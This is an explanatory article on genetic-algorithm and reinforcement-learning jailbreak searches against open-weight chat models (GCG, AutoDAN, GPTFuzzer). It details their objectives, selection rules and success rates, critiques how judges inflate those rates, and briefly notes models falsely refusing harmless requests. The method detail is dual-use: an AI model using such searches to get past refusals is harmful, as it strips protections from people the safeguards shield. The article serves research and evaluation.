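# Genetic and reinforcement-learning jailbreak attacks on open-weight language models: how they search and what their success rates mean

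## Jailbreaks of open-weight models as a search problem

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers train the chat versions of these models to decline harmful requests, but since 2023 researchers have published automatic methods for finding prompts that get an answer anyway. Some of these methods are genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select the most successful prompts and combine or alter them to make new ones. Others use reinforcement learning to train a program to write or edit prompts, rewarding it when a prompt works. Papers on these methods report success rates that are sometimes above 90%. How well such a rate measures a model's safety depends on what the program searched through, what score it optimized, and who or what judged whether a response counted as a success.

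### Open weights and trained refusals

Only some models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are open source, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The others may lack the training data, the training code, the filtering procedures or a permissive licence, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An attacker cares more about what the download includes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for releases that include the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the words and word fragments, called tokens, that a model works with) and enough code to compute the model's full probability distribution for any input. Someone with all that can query the model as often as their hardware allows and calculate how likely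 it was to produce any particular reply.

A language model fresh from its first round of training continues text, and has no particular tendency to decline anything. Safety alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is the further training that makes it refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning. Developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals into a larger set of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and train the model to imitate the lot. It takes surprisingly few refusals: according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier experiments, a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The training adjusts the weights θ to lower this quantity, averaged over pairs of a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*:

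$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model predicts the desired response one token at a time, and the loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of responses to train the model.

Models learn to refuse during training, and they sometimes refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that should decline "How do I shoot someone?" but answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?". Models often refuse the second question too, partly because the refusal statements in their training data lead them to rely on superficial cues in the wording. Training on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements, reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. How refusal works also differs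 between models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse using three different methods, and found that both the method and the model's architecture affected how the model computed a refusal internally. An attack's success rate on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

### What the search looks for

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone broke the manufacturer's restrictions to install their own software. For language models, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, in which an attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into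 a different prompt and sends it to the model. A judge, which may be a rule, a classifier, another model or a person, then evaluates the response and returns true or false.

Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the response with the original request rather than the transformed prompt. The transformation may change the wording so much that a response can suit the new prompt but be useless for the original request.

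Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Published figures for the same attack can differ because papers use different judges and allow different numbers of tries.

All this turns jailbreaking into an optimisation problem. Write *G* for the request, *P* for a candidate prompt and *R* for a response, which the model draws at random from its distribution. In the version given by *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker wants the prompt that comes closest to

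$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(R, G) = \mathrm{True}\big]$$

that is, the prompt whose responses are most likely to satisfy the judge.

Searching for jailbreaks is difficult for two reasons. First, there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens. Second, a yes-or-no judge provides little guidance. If every prompt in the starting set fails, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which prompts came close. Practical attacks therefore optimize a graded substitute for the judge's verdict, and the quality of that substitute limits how well they work.

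### Why ordinary gradient descent is awkward

Gradients were a standard tool for this kind of problem in attacks on image classifiers well before anyone attacked chatbots. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when each number in the input, taken separately, rises slightly. An attacker computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. This works because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts, such as 1%.

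Tokens are discrete, so there is no token partway between "cat" and "dog". The model does convert each token into a vector of numbers, and gradients can be computed for those vectors, but a small step from one token's vector usually lands on a point that matches no token, so it can't be typed into a prompt. Rounding to the nearest token may lose whatever the step had gained. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list three ways researchers have dealt with this: replace the sampling of text with a smooth approximation, optimise the vectors and project them back onto tokens, or use the gradient only as a hint about which whole-token swaps to try.

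Using the gradient as a hint for which tokens to change worked much better than optimising a continuous stand-in for the text, at least in 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two earlier methods of the continuous kind in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The two methods succeeded on 4% and 11% of harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and on none to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much firmer refusals.

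### GCG and AdvBench

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is the baseline for later attacks. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments. The score is the probability that the model opens its response by agreeing and restating the request. They note that rewarding a word of agreement alone would be risky, since a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make agreement more likely. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to choose 256 promising replacements for each position, which gives 5,120 possible single-token swaps. It samples 512 of these, runs the model on each to get the exact score, keeps the best, and repeats. Over 500 steps, it scores roughly 256,000 candidates. The resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish. Attacking one request at a time, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100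 requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests together did better against Llama-2, succeeding on 84% of 100 requests that were not used to optimise it.

GCG's loss is the same quantity as the fine-tuning loss above, with the roles switched. Safety training holds the prompts fixed and changes the weights until a refusal is the likely continuation. GCG holds the weights fixed and changes the prompt until agreement is. With *y*\* for the agreeing opening, it minimises

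$$L(x) = -\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$$

over the suffix tokens in *x*. An agreeing opening is still only a stand-in for a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues' bet was that a model which has begun by agreeing will probably carry on, and their success rates suggest that it often did.

The same paper introduced AdvBench, the test set that much of the later work uses. One half consists of strings that the attacker must get the model to output exactly. The other half, which is what later papers mostly mean by AdvBench, consists of harmful instructions on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and dangerous or illegal advice. For these, any response that makes a reasonable attempt at the request counts as a success. Zou and colleagues give the number of requests as 500, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give 520 in *AutoDAN*, which has been the usual figure since. They also reran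 GCG on the full set as their baseline and got a 45% success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 56% on the first 100 requests in the original paper. These two results for the same method differ by 11 points, so a new attack that beats an old one by ten points may not be a better attack.

### The genetic loop

Genetic algorithms need only a way to score candidates, not gradients. A toy puzzle shows how a score can be enough. Suppose the task is to find a hidden five-letter word, PLANT, among the 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possible strings, and the only feedback on a guess is how many of its letters are in the right place.

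1. *Initialise.* Start with a population of guesses, say PLUMB, GRAND, SHIRT and CHORE.
2. *Score.* The score, which the field calls fitness, is 2 for PLUMB (the P and L), 2 for GRAND (the A and N), 1 for SHIRT and 0 for CHORE.
3. *Select.* Keep PLUMB and GRAND as parents and drop the others.
4. *Recombine.* Cut both parents after the second letter and swap the tails. This step is crossover. It produces PLAND, which scores 4, and GRUMB, which scores 0.
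5. *Mutate.* Change a letter at random. For PLAND, one change in 125 produces PLANT, so this could take a while, but it's a far shorter wait than one in 11.9 million.
6. *Stop* when a guess scores 5 or the allowed number of rounds runs out. Otherwise go back to scoring with the new population.

Most of the progress in this example came from crossover, which combined two half-right guesses that happened to be right in different halves. Crossover suits this puzzle because each letter is scored independently. The sentences in a prompt depend on one another, so splicing two decent prompts can easily produce a bad one.

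The graded score matters just as much. If the feedback had been only "right" or "wrong", all four starting guesses would have tied at zero, selection would have been random, and the search would have become random guessing. In a jailbreak search, the population consists of prompts or reusable templates, and the designer has to find a graded score that serves the same purpose as the letter count.

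### The reinforcement-learning loop

A genetic algorithm that has found PLANT knows nothing about the next puzzle. Reinforcement learning tries to learn something that carries over. NIST describes it as an agent interacting with an environment and learning a policy that maximises its reward. In the word puzzle:

- The *state* is what the agent has to go on, here the current guess and its score.
- An *action* is one move, such as putting an E in the fifth place.
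- The *reward* is the number that comes back, here the change in the score.
- The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.

The agent plays thousands of puzzles with different hidden words. After each batch, the training algorithm shifts the policy so that moves which led to high reward become more likely and moves which led nowhere become less so. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

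$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]$$

The agent would learn to try E before Q without being told anything about English. It would also learn to leave a letter alone once changing it had lowered its score by a point. Given a new hidden word, it would use both strategies from the start.

Reinforcement learning needs many practice attempts, in which the attacker sends prompts to a target model and a judge scores the responses. The action being learned may be anything from choosing one of a few possible edits to writing the whole prompt. NIST notes that an attacker with a good classifier of harmful output can use it as the reward for training a model that generates jailbreaks. The trained model can also learn to exploit the classifier's faults, because training reinforces any prompt that earns reward, even if the response is useless and the classifier scored it highly by mistake.

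### What the attacker can see

How good a score an attack can use depends on its access to the target. Casper and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker gets | Searches it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Responses to chosen prompts | Genetic and reinforcement-learning searches scored on the text of the response |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searches scored on how likely a given reply was |
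| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain | GCG, and everything above |

The labels are less settled than the table suggests. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who also knows the training data, which few open-weight releases include, yet it says that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access". *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks that use only output probabilities as white-box, whereas Casper and colleagues would call them grey-box. Checking what information an attack uses is therefore safer than relying on its label.

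An open-weight model allows all three levels, including retraining, which can remove refusals without a clever prompt. Xu and colleagues exclude retraining and writing the start of the model's response from their threat model, so that any failure comes from the model's own behaviour when prompted. Most work on prompt search makes the same exclusions, at least tacitly.

Researchers have reasons to run a black-box search even on a model whose gradients are available. Casper and colleagues count evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning among the competitive methods for attacking language models, though they are sceptical of black-box attacks in general and regard many of them as roundabout versions of white-box ones. Gradients are less useful for text, and the two approaches find different failures. White-box searches tend to produce unintelligible strings, while many black-box searches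 produce prompts a person could have written. A method that needs only responses can also run unchanged against a closed model. For researchers using such a method, an open-weight target is mostly a convenience, because it is cheap to query and stays the same between experiments.

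## AutoDAN (2023): a genetic algorithm that reads the model's probabilities

Two genetic attacks on open-weight chat models came out in September and October 2023. The earlier one, described in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023), needed only the model's responses. The later one, AutoDAN, also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, which can guide the search even while the model is still refusing.

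### Open Sesame

Lapid and colleagues looked for a universal suffix, a single string of tokens that makes the model answer any harmful request it is added to. The search started from random strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, in populations of 10, 20 or 30, and ran for 100 rounds. In each round, the best fifth of the suffixes survived unchanged. To produce the rest, the algorithm picked each parent by drawing two suffixes at random and taking the better one. It then swapped the ends of paired parents and replaced some tokens at random, much as in the PLANT puzzle.

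The fitness score had to come from text alone. For this they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They converted the target model's response and an agreeing opening into vectors *u* and *v*, and took the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A response close in meaning to the agreeing opening scores near 1. The fitness of a suffix was its average score over 50 training requests, drawn afresh each time. Testing ten suffixes on 50 requests for 100 rounds takes 50,000 responses from the target model, and the largest population needed 150,000. But the attacker gets one suffix to use with every request.

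Lapid and colleagues held back 30% of the AdvBench requests for testing. On these, the suffixes had an average success rate of 94.0% to 95.5% against Vicuna-7B and 97.8% to 98.7% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, depending on the embedding model. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% and 16.3%, respectively.

These figures probably overstate how much harmful help the suffixes obtained. A response counted as a success if it began with the exact target opening and contained none of five refusal phrases. The researchers checked nothing else. One of the printed successes, a reply to a request about poisoning, turns into advice on killing crop pests. The researchers had also set up the conversation so that the model should begin with one fixed phrase if it knew the answer and another if it didn't, which makes the opening weaker evidence of compliance. That may be why Llama-2 "complied" with 16.3% of requests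 without any attack. It may also be why Llama-2 looks easier to attack than Vicuna in these figures, even though both GCG and AutoDAN had much more trouble with Llama-2.

### The affirmative-opening objective

A score based on text also does little to distinguish candidates when the model gives them all the same refusal. Liu and colleagues avoided this in AutoDAN by using GCG's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an agreeing opening. A prompt's fitness *S* is the negative of its loss *L*, so fitter prompts make that opening more likely.

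To compute the loss, the attacker runs the model on the input followed by the opening, multiplies together the probabilities it assigns to each token of the opening, and takes the negative natural log of the product. This doesn't require the model to generate any text. Suppose one prompt gives the opening a probability of one in a billion, and another gives it one in a million. The model will almost certainly not produce the opening for either prompt, and someone reading its responses might see two identical refusals. But the losses are 20.7 and 13.8, so the search can favor the second prompt.

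Anyone who has downloaded the weights can compute these numbers, but a chat service that returns only text doesn't supply them. Liu and colleagues call their main tests white-box, though grey-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, would be enough because AutoDAN never uses a gradient. Liu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they wanted readable prompts, and they argue that the words of a readable prompt don't correspond directly to gradient information. AutoDAN moves whole sentences and replaces words with near-synonyms instead of swapping single tokens.

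(An unrelated attack from the same month has the same name. That one, in *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), does use gradients, and its success rates sometimes appear beside this one's.)

### How the search chooses and changes prompts

AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak in the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) series, which users shared online from 2022. DAN prompts ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. A helper model, GPT-4, rewrites the starting prompt to produce the variants that make up the first population.

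In each round, the fittest prompts go through to the next round unchanged. This is elitism, and it guarantees that the best loss found so far never gets worse. Liu and colleagues kept the top 10%. The algorithm fills the remaining places by drawing parents at random, with better prompts more likely to be drawn. The chance of drawing prompt *i* comes from the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

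$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Take three prompts with invented losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0:

| Prompt | Loss | $e^{-L}$ | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.35 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.08 |

The third column is the probability the model gives to the agreeing opening, since the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Softmax selection therefore picks each prompt in proportion to how likely it makes that opening. Prompt C is still picked about one time in twelve, which keeps some variety in the population.

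Selection depends only on the differences between losses. Adding 10 to all three would make the opening about 22,000 times less likely for each prompt and leave the selection chances unchanged. The search can therefore make progress even while every prompt is still failing. But large differences make the choice almost certain. Between the prompts with losses of 20.7 and 13.8, the algorithm would pick the one with the lower loss 999 times in 1,000. The population can then fill up with relatives of a single prompt and stop improving.

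The algorithm then pairs the parents and, half the time, swaps sentences between the two at up to five points. Each resulting prompt has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it again. Liu and colleagues call the method up to this point AutoDAN-GA.

The full method, AutoDAN-HGA (the H is for "hierarchical"), adds a search over words, with five rounds of word changes for every round of sentence changes. The algorithm scores each word, except very common ones, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's previous score so that one odd round doesn't count for too much. High-scoring words tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. This scoring is crude because a word that contributes nothing will score well if it appears in good prompts. Still, the word search seems to help the algorithm keep improving its prompts. In the run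 that Liu and colleagues plot, the simpler version's loss levelled off while the full version's kept falling.

The search stops when the target model's response contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 iterations.

### Results on three open models

Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the 520 AdvBench requests on Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B (another early open chat model) and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran Llama-2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can put in front of a conversation. Their main judge was keyword matching. Because a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be off topic, they added a second judge, asking GPT-4 whether the response was essentially an answer to the request. The table gives the keyword-matching rate first and GPT-4's second, in percent:

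| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten starting prompt | 34.2 / 33.8 | 36.2 / 35.4 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| GCG | 97.1 / 87.5 | 98.1 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 43.1 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3 / 95.0 | 98.3 / 94.6 | 56.2 / 58.5 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7 / 91.7 | 98.5 / 93.7 | 60.8 / 65.6 |

Vicuna and Guanaco are so easy to jailbreak that results on them don't separate the methods. On Vicuna, AutoDAN-HGA, the full version of AutoDAN, succeeds on only three more of the 520 requests than GCG when scored by keyword matching. When GPT-4 judges the responses, GCG beats AutoDAN-HGA on Guanaco, and the simpler version of AutoDAN beats it on both models.

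The case for AutoDAN therefore rests on Llama-2, where the full version succeeded on 316 requests, against 236 for GCG and 12 for the handwritten prompt. Both scoring methods give the same order. GPT-4 counted more AutoDAN successes than keyword matching, 65.6% against 60.8%. One likely reason is that a model sometimes answers and then warns that the activity is illegal, which keyword matching counts as a refusal.

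Many of the 520 requests in AdvBench are near-copies of each other. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that re-tested 18 attacks on 33 models, counts only 58 distinct behaviours among them after merging requests for the same thing. A prompt that works for one request will often work for its near-copies, so the results provide much less evidence than 520 independent tests would.

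### Perplexity: how natural the prompts look

Liu and colleagues wanted prompts that read like ordinary text, and they measured this with perplexity. It depends on how well a language model predicts a text, token by token. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁ … *w*_N, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where *q* is the probability given by a reference model, in this case the older and much smaller GPT-2. A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.

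GCG's prompts had average perplexities between 459 and 1,532, depending on the target model. Prompts from the full version of AutoDAN averaged between 39 and 54, and the handwritten prompt averaged 23. A filter that rejected high-perplexity inputs cut GCG's success rates sharply but left AutoDAN's unchanged.

AutoDAN's prompts are far closer to natural text than GCG's, but the search made them less natural than the prompt it began with. Their perplexity was highest on Llama-2, the hardest of the three targets. Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, so a fluent paragraph that makes no sense can have low perplexity.

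### What the search added to its starting prompt

Since AutoDAN begins with a human jailbreak and uses GPT-4 to rewrite it, one might wonder how much the genetic algorithm itself does. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 by starting with a bare version and adding the other parts in turn:

| Version | Keyword matching | GPT-4 judge | Seconds per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic search from a generic assistant prompt | 27.3% | 28.1% | 838 |
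| + handwritten jailbreak as the start | 41.5% | 42.1% | 767 |
| + rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 58.5% | 723 |
| + word-level search | 60.8% | 65.6% | 715 |

The bare version, which has neither the handwritten jailbreak nor GPT-4's rewriting, still succeeded on 27.3% of requests, compared with 2.3% for the handwritten jailbreak without any search. So the search matters a lot. But the handwritten jailbreak and GPT-4's rewriting, which both bring in outside knowledge, contributed about 29 of the next 33 points. The word-level search, which gives the full method its name, contributed fewer than five points by keyword matching and seven by GPT-4's scoring.

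The exact split depends on the order in which the parts were added. Liu and colleagues also give one figure per version with no error range. The last step's gain is the least certain, because its 4.6 points amount to 24 requests. A further test on 100 requests gives some separate support for the value of GPT-4's rewriting. In that test, the simpler AutoDAN reached 51% with a first population written by GPT-4 and 33% with one made by swapping in synonyms from a dictionary.

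Running time fell with each addition because the better versions succeeded sooner and stopped. GCG took 922 seconds per request on the same hardware. Even at 715 seconds per request, running the attack on all of AdvBench takes about four days on one high-end GPU.

### Reusing prompts on other models and requests

To measure transfer, Liu and colleagues took the prompts found on one model and tried them on the others. These are the keyword-matching rates for the full method:

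| Prompts found on | Tried on Vicuna-7B | Tried on Guanaco-7B | Tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 97.7% | 70.6% | 6.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 73.7% | 98.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72.9% | 73.1% | 60.8% |

Prompts found on Llama-2 worked about 73% of the time on the two easier models, but prompts found on those models almost never worked on Llama-2. GCG's suffixes did worse in every case, working at most 14% of the time on a model they weren't optimised for.

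Liu and colleagues suggest that meaningful prompts transfer better because they aren't fitted to one model's gradients. That's plausible, but the results in the table also have simpler explanations. The handwritten prompt already succeeded on more than a third of requests to Vicuna and Guanaco, and all of AutoDAN's prompts are derived from it. The stopping rule probably explains some of the asymmetry. A search on Vicuna ends as soon as Vicuna stops refusing, which may be very early, so the search doesn't keep strengthening the prompt to the level Llama-2 requires.

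Prompts found on a model that is harder to attack are not always stronger. When Liu and colleagues tried the full method's prompts on the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, those found on Vicuna succeeded 70.8% of the time and those found on Llama-2, the harder model, succeeded 65.8% of the time. Nearly all the prompts failed on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where those found on Llama-2 succeeded on 0.8% of requests.

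The researchers also tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the dataset, using the same target model. The full method's prompts worked 81.0% of the time on Vicuna and 79.4% on Guanaco, but only 28.1% on Llama-2, less than half their success rate on the requests they were written for. Much of AutoDAN's success on Llama-2 therefore came from fitting a prompt to one request.

### Does a likelier opening mean a harmful answer?

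Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, tested how well the loss that AutoDAN shares with GCG predicts a harmful answer. They ran GCG on four Llama and Gemma models and labelled 800 responses by hand. Prompts with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They then forced the models to begin with the agreeing opening, which amounts to a perfect score, and many of the responses still failed.

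Other work is consistent with the loss being useful up to a point. For suffixes aimed at Vicuna-13B, *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports that a high loss generally meant failure, while a low loss did not distinguish successes from failures. The loss was more informative in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), where successful attempts on average began and ended with lower losses than failed ones, although the absolute loss could remain high. Together, these results suggest that the loss is good for ruling out hopeless prompts but much less useful for choosing among promising ones. None of the three papers tested AutoDAN's genetic search, so how far their results apply to it is partly a guess.

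A fixed opening can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model would rarely use that opening, the search is harder than it needs to be, and the attack may fail for that reason. When Zhu and colleagues instead chose openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%.

### The refusal list as both finish line and judge

AutoDAN stops when the response contains no listed refusal phrase, and keyword matching then counts that response as a success. Each further round is another chance for a useless response without those phrases to end the search and be counted as a jailbreak. GCG used the same stopping rule in these experiments, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but both success rates may be too high.

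Liu and colleagues checked their judges against people, although on a small sample from GCG rather than AutoDAN. Five people voted on Llama-2's responses to the first 50 AdvBench requests. The majority found that seven responses (14%) answered the request, and keyword matching also counted seven. But the two agreed on only 76% of individual responses and had just one success in common. Keyword matching reached the same total because it wrongly counted six responses as successes and missed six real ones.

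GPT-4 agreed with the people on 90% of the responses and counted 24% as successes. By the same arithmetic, it found all seven real successes and added five that the people had rejected. Some of those five may be responses that OpenAI's content filter blocked from being judged, which the researchers counted as successes.

Later comparisons also found problems with keyword matching. *HarmBench* found that it agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier trained for the purpose, and *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found a marked lack of correlation with human judgement. AutoDAN's results don't depend entirely on keyword matching, because GPT-4 also judged the responses. Its verdicts, which weren't used to decide when to stop the search, gave success rates of 91.7% on Vicuna and 65.6% on Llama-2. This is a better check than the phrase list, but it measures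 only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful.

### Llama-2 with its system prompt

The 60.8% was also measured on Llama-2 without a system prompt. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that the genetic algorithm does poorly on Llama-2 with a robust system prompt. Such a prompt is realistic, since Llama-2's default one contains explicit guidelines against harmful content. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that including this default prompt substantially reduced the success of a quite different attack, which edits the model's weights. The Qwen models' minimal default prompt made hardly any difference to that attack's success.

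*HarmBench* reports a much lower success rate for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On its 200 standard requests, with a trained classifier as the judge, AutoDAN succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for GCG. The benchmark also used a weaker helper model, Mixtral, in place of GPT-4. But with the same helper, requests and judge, AutoDAN reached 89.5% on Vicuna-7B and 93.0% on Mistral-7B, where it beat GCG. The problem was therefore specific to the Llama-2 family, and the obvious possible explanation is a system prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) re-tested AutoDAN on Llama-2 and found a success rate of only 4%, even by keyword matching, though its adapted set-up was not meant to reproduce the original scores.

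Liu and colleagues compare the problem to vanishing gradients, where a neural network stops learning because the signal used to update it has shrunk almost to nothing. Softmax selection could cause a similar problem here. If the system prompt makes the agreeing opening about equally unlikely for every candidate, the losses are nearly equal and the algorithm picks parents almost at random.

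## GPTFuzzer (2023): evolving a pool of jailbreak templates

GPTFuzzer searches for jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for the harmful request. It needs only the target model's responses, whereas AutoDAN needs the model's token probabilities and writes a new prompt for each request. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from fuzzing, a standard way of finding bugs in software.

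### From software bugs to templates

Fuzzing, which dates from 1990, means running a program on many random or altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. A typical fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes it, runs the program on the new version, and adds that version to the pool if the program crashed or ran code that no earlier input had reached. Keeping inputs that reach new code is useful because crashes are rare. For example, an image viewer might crash only on a file with a valid header and an impossible width. A file with a valid header and an ordinary width causes no crash, but it does reach new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it.

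GPTFuzzer follows the same loop:

1. Pick a template from the pool.
2. Have a helper model, in this case ChatGPT, change it.
3. Put a harmful question in the slot and send the prompt to the target model.
4. Keep the new template if a judge decides that the attack succeeded, and discard it otherwise.

Yu and colleagues took the 77 handwritten templates in the starting pool from an earlier collection, keeping only those that would work with any question and in a single message.

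Software fuzzers often change inputs by flipping bits or moving blocks of data, which would turn most prose into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer uses a helper model to change its templates. The model makes five kinds of change: *generate* (a new template in a similar style), *crossover* (a blend of two templates), *expand*, *shorten* and *rephrase*. RLbreaker, a 2024 attack, reuses these five changes but trains an agent to choose among them.

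A language model has no equivalent of newly reached code, so the search is guided only by the judge's verdicts. When GPTFuzzer tests each template on 100 questions, the verdicts combine into a score between 0 and 1, and any template that works at least once stays in the pool. With a single question, the score is either 0 or 1. Every failed template is discarded, and the first success ends the search. As the paper describes the procedure, a single-question search therefore never edits a template it has generated, so every prompt it tries is one edit away from a starting template.

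### Choosing which template to change

Picking the most successful template every time would be a mistake, because a template that has had only a few tries may be better than its record suggests. Gamblers facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts have the same problem, which is why statisticians call it a bandit problem. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each template this score and picks the highest:

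$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward the template has earned, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has picked it, *N* is the number of rounds so far, and *c* sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. Take *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5:

| Template | Average reward | Times picked | Uncertainty bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
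| A | 0.4 | 39 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The algorithm picks B, although A's average reward is four times as high. If B's average is still 0.1 after four more tries, its score drops just below A's, and the algorithm goes back to A.

Yu and colleagues found that UCB could still spend too much of the budget on one family of templates. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that arranges the templates in a tree, with the handwritten ones at the top and each new template below the one it came from. To choose a template, it starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score, calculated with much the same formula as UCB, until it reaches a template with no children.

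Ordinary tree search would never pick a template again once it had a child in the tree. MCTS-Explore therefore has a chance of stopping at each step on the way down, which was 10% in the settings that *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives for the published version of the method. It also reduces the reward by 0.1 for each step in the path, to discourage long lines of descent, but any successful template receives at least 0.2. Because of this minimum, a child of a handwritten template, whose path has two steps, receives 0.2 whether it works on 1% or 40% of the questions.

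### Four grades of response

To train a judge, Yu and colleagues first had to decide what counts as a jailbreak. They sorted responses into four grades:

- *Full refusal*: the model declines the request.
- *Partial refusal*: the model plays the role or adopts the tone that the template asks for, but withholds the harmful content.
- *Partial compliance*: the model gives the harmful content along with a warning.
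- *Full compliance*: the model gives the content without any warning.

The last two count as jailbreaks. Keyword matching is likely to get the middle two wrong.

The researchers then put 100 questions into each of the 77 handwritten templates, collected ChatGPT's 7,700 responses, and labelled them all by hand. They used 80% of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier. The remaining 1,540 responses, which were to different questions, served to compare it with four other judges:

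| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Non-jailbreaks wrongly flagged | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| Refusal rules | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |

The refusal rules' 71.0% accuracy makes them look better than they were. Judging from the figures, about 35% of the responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 65% of the time. The rules missed two thirds of the jailbreaks, so they would have understated the success rate on these responses.

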